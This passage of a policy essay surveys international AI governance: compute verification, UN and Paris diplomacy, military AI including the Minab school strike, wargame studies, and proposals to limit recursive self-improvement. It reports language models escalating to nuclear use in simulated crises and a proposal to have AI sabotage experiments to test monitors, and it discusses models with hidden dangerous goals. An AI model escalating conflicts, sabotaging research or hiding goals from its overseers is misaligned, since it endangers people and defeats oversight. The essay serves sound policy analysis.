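These figures exaggerate the danger because they leave out the compute a developer needs for experiments, which at OpenAI's ratio would make the total about ten times higher. Efficiency may also improve more slowly for small runs than for large ones. But a violator could spread the same run over a year and use only 80 chips, and if efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, a run that needs 290 chips would need only 29 a year later. Verification can probably constrain the largest projects for several years, but it can't keep a particular level of capability out of reach indefinitely.

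### Where diplomacy stands

No agreement between governments so far requires this kind of checking. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, which closely resembles the commission Ho and colleagues proposed. The dialogue and the panel both deal only with non-military AI. In February 2026 the assembly appointed the panel's members over American objections. The panel can tell governments what the evidence supports, but it has no power to inspect data centres.

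In September 2026, a group of leaders called for companies to test frontier AI models before release and let independent experts evaluate them. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists signatories from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, along with the European Commission. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. On Dafoe's scale, this institution would be a standards agency with some of the powers of an inspecting body.

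The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China alone have received more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute since 2022, so the signatories are mostly asking for limits on data centres in other countries. They have some leverage because the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and the signatories together form a large market for AI services. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's presidency of the G20.

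France held its own meeting on 9 November. The resulting Paris Call commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, shared reporting of serious incidents and safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. The list remained open, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

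The Paris Call directly covers some of the leading developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, which is fair because the text sets no shared limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise. The Dutch version lists verification among the urgent priorities, while the same sentence in the Canadian version leaves it out, and neither specifies who would verify what.

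The most important talks are between Washington and Beijing. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Both report that the next exchange is scheduled for no later than November. In September, Trump and Xi also discussed human control of military decisions, which the next section covers.

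An incident channel is a good place to start because it works without verification. If an American model broke into a Chinese network during a test, Washington could explain that this was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. The channel also partly answers Anthropic's question about an AI equivalent of the Cold War hotline, though so far it connects only governments. It will help only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis.

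On Dafoe's ladder, the Paris Call and the US-China understanding are both agreements without legal force. The Paris Call contains more detailed promises, but the US-China understanding includes the two states that any treaty would need. If Washington and Beijing let each other's experts test a verification method on a small, unimportant data centre, that would be an early sign of progress. They would learn whether the method worked without having to reveal much or stop training any models.

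## The case for international rules on military AI

Governments can't yet verify limits on the training of frontier AI, but their armed forces already use AI in war, and diplomats have discussed rules for some military AI since 2014. Military AI has at least four quite different uses, and a good argument for regulating one may not hold for another.

| Use | What the AI does | Argument for a rule | Argument against |
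|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Selects a target and attacks it | Commanders can't judge an attack they can't foresee | Autonomy works when an enemy jams radio links, and may be more precise |
| Targeting support | Suggests targets for people to approve | People in a hurry may approve without checking | AI may catch errors that people miss |
| Cyber operations | Finds and exploits flaws in networks | Attacks can spread, or look like preparation for war | Attackers can hide, so nobody could enforce the rule |
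| Nuclear command | Warns of attacks, advises leaders or transmits orders | A false alarm could kill millions | Automatic retaliation might deter a surprise attack |

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without further human intervention. Simple ones have long existed. For example, many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. Campaigners worry more about drones that search a wide area for people or vehicles to attack.

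International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to call off an attack if it would harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doubts that commanders can make these judgements when they don't know what a weapon will strike, or when and where. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those that target people directly. It would also limit what types of target other autonomous weapons may strike, and where, for how long and at what scale they may be used. The treaty would ban a drone that hunts soldiers but would probably allow a ship's anti-missile gun.

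Russia and the United States say existing law is enough, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). This is a reasonable argument about unpredictable weapons, since a commander who launches one with no idea what it will hit is probably already breaking the law. A treaty would mainly make that explicit. The proposed ban on weapons that target people would be new, because current law doesn't forbid machines from attacking enemy soldiers as such. The argument for it is largely ethical. An ICRC expert quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objects that such weapons reduce human life to data and algorithms. This won't persuade someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths if the machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

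Accountability is another reason for a rule. If a drone attacks a wedding, the commander can blame the software and the manufacturer can blame the commander. A treaty could make whoever launches the weapon answerable for what it does. Courts might reach the same result under existing law, but they would need access to classified software and records.

The main military reason for autonomy is jamming. Russia and Ukraine both disrupt the radio links that drones depend on, and a drone that can finish an attack alone may get through when a piloted one can't. Autonomy also makes weapons faster. If one side's weapons react within a second, the other side can't wait for a person to decide, so each may delegate more to machines than it would like. This is a good argument for limiting both sides, and it is also why neither would accept a limit alone.

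Supporters of autonomy add that software doesn't panic or take revenge, so it could spare civilians. The ICRC replies that recent high-technology wars have brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation, though this doesn't show that precise weapons made those wars worse. An army that finds targets faster may attack more of them. Suppose that 2% of 200 strikes hit the wrong place. If AI halves the error rate to 1% but raises the number of strikes to 1,000, mistaken strikes rise from 4 to 10.

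### Maven and the Minab school strike

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and suggests targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably chosen many of those targets before the war, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each one.

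On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

Most of what is public about the cause of the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation. It cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline goes too far, because AI was only one of the causes the officials gave and the Pentagon has published nothing.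 Members of Congress demanded the review's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still hadn't released them by late November.

The public therefore doesn't know whether Maven picked the site itself or passed on an old entry from a target list, or whether an analyst checked it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Dario Amodei said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played. In the opinion of the retired general David Petraeus, a human made the final decision.

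If Petraeus is right, the usual proposals would not have prevented the Minab strike, because a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered it and a rule requiring human approval would have allowed it. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) calls such mistakes a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But people also make them without AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps.

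A useful rule for AI targeting support would have to govern how people check each target, including how recent the images must be and who can stop a strike. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets in a day would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. A superpower can supply that many people, but only if it hasn't cut the offices that do the checks.

US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, has since tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI could help here because software could compare every target file with the latest images and flag the ones that no longer match. It won't help if the verification system draws on the same old records as the targeting system.

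### Cyber operations and nuclear command

A cyberattack can spread far beyond its target. In 2017 Russian military intelligence aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, but it also disabled companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. AI agents that choose their own next steps could make such accidents more likely. A victim may also mistake spying for the start of an attack, particularly if the intruder is inside a power grid or a military network.

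In 2015 UN members endorsed voluntary norms that include not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. A binding version would be hard to enforce, because attackers disguise themselves and governments rarely want to reveal how they identified an attacker. A ban on AI hacking tools would be worse, since defenders use the same tools to find and repair flaws. Rules that put certain targets off limits are more promising. Two nuclear powers both gain if they keep their AI out of each other's nuclear command networks, although neither could easily confirm that the other was complying.

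The case for a rule is simplest for nuclear command. In September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet warning system to report incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A fully automatic system might have ordered a launch.

The counterargument is deterrence. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure it could retaliate even if a surprise attack killed its leaders, and an enemy that expects retaliation has less reason to strike first. But leaders would give up little by promising human control, because submarines can provide much of the same assurance with people in charge, and few leaders want to hand over the decision to retaliate.

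Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House statement quoted by Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Beijing's written account contained the same commitment. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand control to AI.

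The Lima wording covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president who acted on a false warning from an AI system would still meet its terms, because a human made the decision. Two months earlier, about 60 states at a summit in Seoul had backed broader wording, which also required human involvement in the actions that inform a nuclear decision. China didn't join them, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. It then accepted the narrower Lima wording, although it may have declined the Seoul document for reasons other than the broader wording.

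### What wargames with language models show

Researchers have also put language models in simulated crises to test whether AI would make real ones more dangerous. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose among 27 actions, from sending a message to launching a nuclear strike. The team ran the simulation separately with five models, all now obsolete. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to be a safe assistant.

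Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

That 95% is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. The models had nothing at stake, they may have recognised that they were playing a game, and the rules offered them increasingly severe nuclear options. Comparing models with people helps a little. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to language models and more than 100 national security experts. The two groups broadly agreed but differed on particular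 actions. Describing the players to the models as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that the models simulated real people poorly. But the experts were also playing a game, and there is no data on how leaders behave in a nuclear war between two nuclear powers.

These studies show that AI advice can depend on which model gives it, how users instruct the model and whether it has a deadline. An army should want to know this before a crisis, so the results are a good argument for compulsory testing, but a much weaker one for a ban.

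### Which weapons states have managed to limit

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth looked at earlier attempts to restrict weapons. They concluded that states are more likely to accept a limit on a weapon that seems horrible and has little military value. The limit is more likely to last if it is clear, if few countries have to agree to it, and if each can tell whether the others comply.

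| Weapon | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Ban on use in war, 1925 | Germany and Britain didn't use it on each other's troops in the Second World War, largely for fear of retaliation; Italy used it in Ethiopia and Japan in China |
| Submarines against merchant ships | Crews must first reach safety, 1936 | Collapsed in the Second World War, because a submarine that surfaced to give warning lost its advantage |
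| Blinding lasers | Ban on use and transfer, 1995 | Has held so far; armies had little need for them |
| Anti-personnel mines | Complete ban, 1997 | Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not |

The ICRC cites blinding lasers as proof that states can ban a weapon before it spreads. By Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, the laser ban is a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons in general, which armies badly want and already use, but a better one for a narrow ban on machines that target people. Landmines are a more worrying precedent, because several European countries have recently left the treaty banning them over fear of Russia.

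Clear rules are also more likely to hold after a mistake. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany mostly avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft hit London, apparently by accident. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint soon ended. An AI system that attacked the wrong target could damage an agreement in a similar way.

Software makes compliance especially hard to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval before attacking may look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner can turn one into the other with an update. Inspectors would have to read the code, which could also show them how to deceive or disable the weapon. Counting chips, the basis of most plans for verifying limits on frontier training, doesn't help much here because a targeting program may run on one cheap processor. Scharre and Lamberth suggest basing limits on things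 that others can observe, such as a weapon's physical features or behaviour.

Matthijs Maas is more hopeful in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), which draws lessons from nuclear weapons. One is that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon even when they can't stop it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Maas also finds that organised groups of experts can start arms control, as scientists did during the Cold War.

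In his third lesson, he warns campaigners that a promise of "meaningful human control" may be largely inadequate, because complex systems whose parts interact quickly have accidents that operators can't prevent. For example, Patriot missile batteries, which are partly automated air defences, shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003 while American crews were supervising them.

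### Confidence-building measures

Governments that can't agree on a ban can still try to prevent accidents through confidence-building measures, such as sharing information, notifying rivals of exercises and agreeing how forces should behave when they meet. The usual model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules to help American and Soviet warships avoid collisions and provocations without limiting either navy's weapons. Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They also proposed ways of marking autonomous systems and making some areas off-limits to them.

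These measures need little verification, because each side can see whether the other's drones keep their distance. They are also compatible with competition. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) recommends steps of this kind because they would not put unrealistic constraints on military innovation. Their light constraints are also a weakness, because they would not protect a person whom an autonomous weapon targets as intended.

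The broadest set of promises is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The endorsing states promise to review weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them and be able to switch off systems that act in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 left this out. The declaration isn't binding and sets up no body to check compliance.

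The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain have lost support over time. The ICRC saw the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, as a sign of appetite for political action, and the United States and China backed its call to action. China withdrew its support at the Seoul summit in 2024. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither the United States nor China signed.

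Talks between the two governments have gone somewhat better. They agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026. Their militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The memorandum isn't specific to AI, but officers on both sides would need a way to reach each other if an autonomous vessel rammed a ship in the South China Sea.

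### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries seeking a binding treaty work mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and members created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision that all the others support.

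The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so its votes give a better idea of what most governments want. In 2023 one of its committees passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five, with the United States in favour, Russia against and China abstaining, according to Breaking Defense. But the resolution was easy to support because it didn't oblige any government to give up a weapon.

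States find it harder to agree on definitions. China says it supports a ban, but counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban under this definition would change almost nothing. Turkey opposes a binding instrument and, in a UN transcript, insists that references to human judgement and control must not require constant direct control of a weapon. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned that a poor definition adopted only for the sake of consensus could damage the discussions for decades.

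The expert group nevertheless adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026 that set out elements a future agreement might contain. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. At the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

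*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the proposal for a treaty by 2028. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, the important parts of the text were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

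The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The experts' previous mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument", not to draft the instrument itself. The new mandate is slight progress after 12 years, and Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding result.

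Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that willing states must now look outside the CCW, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. A separate treaty could contain real prohibitions and might make autonomous weapons that target people disreputable, which could influence companies and some armies. But it would probably not bind the United States, Russia or China, and their neighbours might hesitate to give up weapons that a larger enemy kept.

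### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, during the Geneva conference, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held talks in Shenzhen. In a television interview the next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

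The first of these rules could cover every drone that chooses a target, while the last might require only that a person order the start of a campaign, after which AI could choose all the targets. None of them defines involvement, so an officer who approves a target every 86 seconds could count as involved.

China's written account is even vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to always keep AI under human control, but the article does not mention military use. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included Bessent's agreement. Trump warned at the same meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans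 in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

The Shenzhen understanding could cover far more than the Lima statement of 2024, including conventional weapons that armies use every day, but Beijing could deny having agreed to it. Both governments published the Lima statement, so each can hold the other to its wording. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they put even one sentence on military AI in writing there, other governments will learn which of Bessent's versions they meant.

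## The case for international limits on recursive self-improvement

Rules for military AI restrict what armed forces do with a system once they have it. Limits on recursive self-improvement would restrict how companies develop AI in the first place, before any particular system had done harm. Supporters justify this unusual step with an argument in four parts:

1. If AI systems do most AI research, they could improve faster than people can check them.
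2. The first developer to reach that point could gain a lead that no rival ever closes.
3. A developer or country that stops alone gives that lead to somebody less careful.
4. States therefore have to adopt limits together.

### How well the argument holds up

The claim about oversight has the best evidence, because people already check less of what AI produces. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Fewer comments might just mean better code, but the paper also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw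 code anymore."

Losing track of the code is dangerous only if the systems it produces are flawed. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more common and less understood as models build their successors. It also says that capable models might solve the problem, or stop if they couldn't. Nobody has seen enough generations of such models to know which is more likely.

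The evidence for a permanent lead is much weaker. By the earlier calculations, a six-month lead becomes decisive only if the feedback is strong and stays strong through many doublings, and the public data don't show this. Supporters of limits don't need to claim that a lead would be permanent to argue that self-improvement is dangerous, since a process that escaped human control would be a disaster even if several developers were equally advanced.

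Advocates of international limits need the premise that a lead can become permanent to show that no developer can risk stopping alone. If that premise is true, a careful developer that pauses for three months might never catch up with its rivals. Otherwise, it would lose some sales and later recover.

Anthropic's conduct fits both views. Until February 2026 it promised never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It then dropped the promise, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). In November, though, the company chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals, which suggests that competition leaves room for short delays.

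A modest slowdown can start in one country, particularly the one with most of the world's AI chips, but a halt of decades needs an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

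### What each proposal would restrict

| What it restricts | Who could start it | Must it define self-improvement? | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but companies report how much research AI does | One company or government | No | A company that reports honestly and carries on |
| Research that none of the responsible staff understand | One company or government | No | A single well-hidden flaw |
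| Research above an agreed level of automation | One government, or several together | Yes | Work just below the level |
| Use of a new model for AI research, for a fixed time | One company or government | No | Research with older models |
| Frontier development, during a pause | Leading companies in several countries | Yes, if it triggers the pause | A secret project |
| Self-improvement itself, immediately | Companies, under pressure from governments | Yes | Anything companies call by another name |
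| Large training runs and some research | The United States and China, then other states | Partly | Many small experiments |

Reporting is the least demanding option. Chan and colleagues, as summarised by Bodkin and colleagues, want companies to track how well AI performs research tasks, how fast methods improve and what staff think. They also suggest ordering an AI system to sabotage experiments to test whether the company's monitors notice. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures on how much of their research AI does, but neither has named a figure at which it would slow down, so a government could see the figures rise without knowing when to act.

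Comprehension audits would determine when work must stop. Independent auditors would work inside a company for months and choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They would question the people responsible at short notice, for up to about ninety minutes. The staff could use AI to find documents but not to answer the questions. For each important aspect of the design, at least one of them would have to show a thorough understanding. If they failed, the company would stop developing that work, and hold back any release that depended on it, until the staff understood it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its right to release anything.

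A company could audit a random sample of its projects instead of all of them. If a share f of its projects would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When a quarter of the projects would fail, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding one. When only 5% would fail, it takes 90. Random audits are therefore a good way to detect a general decline in understanding, but they are likely to miss a single hidden flaw. If one project in a thousand were bad, 17 audits would miss it more than 98% of the time.

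Staff also wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. A team could therefore pass the audit even if its model had a dangerous goal the team didn't know about. No company has yet tried such an audit. Auditors who rely on a company for access or income may also hesitate to fail it.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. A threshold between the two lets ordinary work continue and adds protection only where the danger is greater. Much depends on who applies it. METR, for example, doubted Anthropic's judgement that it was still below its own warning threshold. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which 22 organisations had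 signed by late September, asks governments to replace the limits companies set for themselves with a common threshold that outsiders verify.

### Waiting periods and pauses

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began to argue that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

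Suppose a developer takes 120 days to get from one model to the next and can't start on the next one until a required wait ends. A 14-day wait makes each cycle 12% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer. If automation cut the cycle to 30 days, the 14-day wait would make it 47% longer, and the 90-day wait would make it four times as long. A fixed wait slows a fast cycle much more than a slow one, which is useful in a safety rule. These figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

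*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a waiting period, and a cap on the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. It responds to an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories left open when those tools should be used to slow research down.

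In June, Anthropic had asked for something similar, a verifiable option to slow or pause. For a pause to be credible, it said, several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic says it expects it would join such a pause. This commits it to little for now, because the systems for checking compliance don't exist. Whether the company keeps its promise to help build them will better show how serious it is.

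### Immediate limits

In September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence (Reuters, *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, 2026). He asked for independent verification instead of self-reporting (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

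In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) takes up Türk's request on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. He wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement now, until research has made it safe, and to invest in hardware that could verify a later deal between the United States and China. He also opposes any law that would shield AI companies from liability. AI Safety Connect's statement adds calls for an independent authority with power over models that companies use only internally, and for an international capacity to shut systems down in a crisis.

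Pressure can work faster than a treaty, but neither statement specifies how much automation is too much. Without that threshold, a company could agree to limit self-improvement and change nothing, arguing that people still approve each step. An earlier campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, they have not done so.

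### The MIRI draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty is the most complete proposal and the strictest. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. A small council would govern it, starting with those two and perhaps adding a few other states with power over AI development. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and inspectors would check that they used only permitted methods. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, and research on narrow systems such as self-driving cars would continue.

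The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and his co-authors say that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think a cap on compute would fail without the ban, because within a few years better methods would let small, unmonitored clusters match a banned training run. A sudden discovery, or a way of building AI that needs few chips, could defeat the cap even sooner.

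Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a forbidden project. The treaty would then resemble the threats of sabotage discussed earlier and carry some of the same risk of war. An agreed procedure for inspecting first would reduce that risk, but a nuclear power that had decided to cheat might still retaliate.

The halt would last until researchers had shown over several years that they could make AI pursue the intended goals, and until governments had strong controls on misuse. The paper says this may take decades. It proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as governments become more worried.

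### What 25 researchers think of red lines

Most proposals assume that AI researchers regard automated research as a serious danger. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers for their views in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven had written relevant papers, eight came from conference workshops, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were at universities.

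Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would amplify other dangers, and 17 feared that institutions would adapt too slowly. Only six mentioned the concentration of power. Bodkin and colleagues, using a chart from the same study, count 14 who rated automation as a serious or primary risk. The gap suggests that the result depends on how the interviews are classified. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts.

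The reasons interviewees gave are more useful than the counts, because the sample can't show what the profession believes. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people who worry about a subject are more willing to discuss it. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so some sceptics may have changed their minds.

The interviewees were divided on red lines, which the study defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw problems. A forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a government could ban models that score above 90% on a test of research skill, but the ban might catch a harmless model and miss a dangerous one that scored lower or never took the test. A vaguer rule against "autonomous self-improvement" would fit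 the danger better, but nobody could tell whether a company had broken it, since even ordinary software that makes code run faster improves a computer system.

Interviewees also worried about verification. One frontier researcher called it "a nightmare", and others feared that enforcement would require intolerable surveillance. Some also doubted that anyone could impose a limit late enough to avoid blocking useful work but early enough to be useful. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it.

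These are good objections to red lines based on self-improvement, but they have less force against other limits. Speed is only loosely related to dangerous driving, yet police can enforce a speed limit because they can measure speed. Similarly, an inspector can check how many days a company waited or how much compute it used without deciding whether its research was recursive. Such a rule will sometimes restrict harmless work, and how much of that is acceptable depends on how bad one thinks a missed danger would be.

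### Antitrust law and the SAFE AI Act draft

American companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break the law. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies coordinated on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that a slowdown would reduce what subscribers get for their money.

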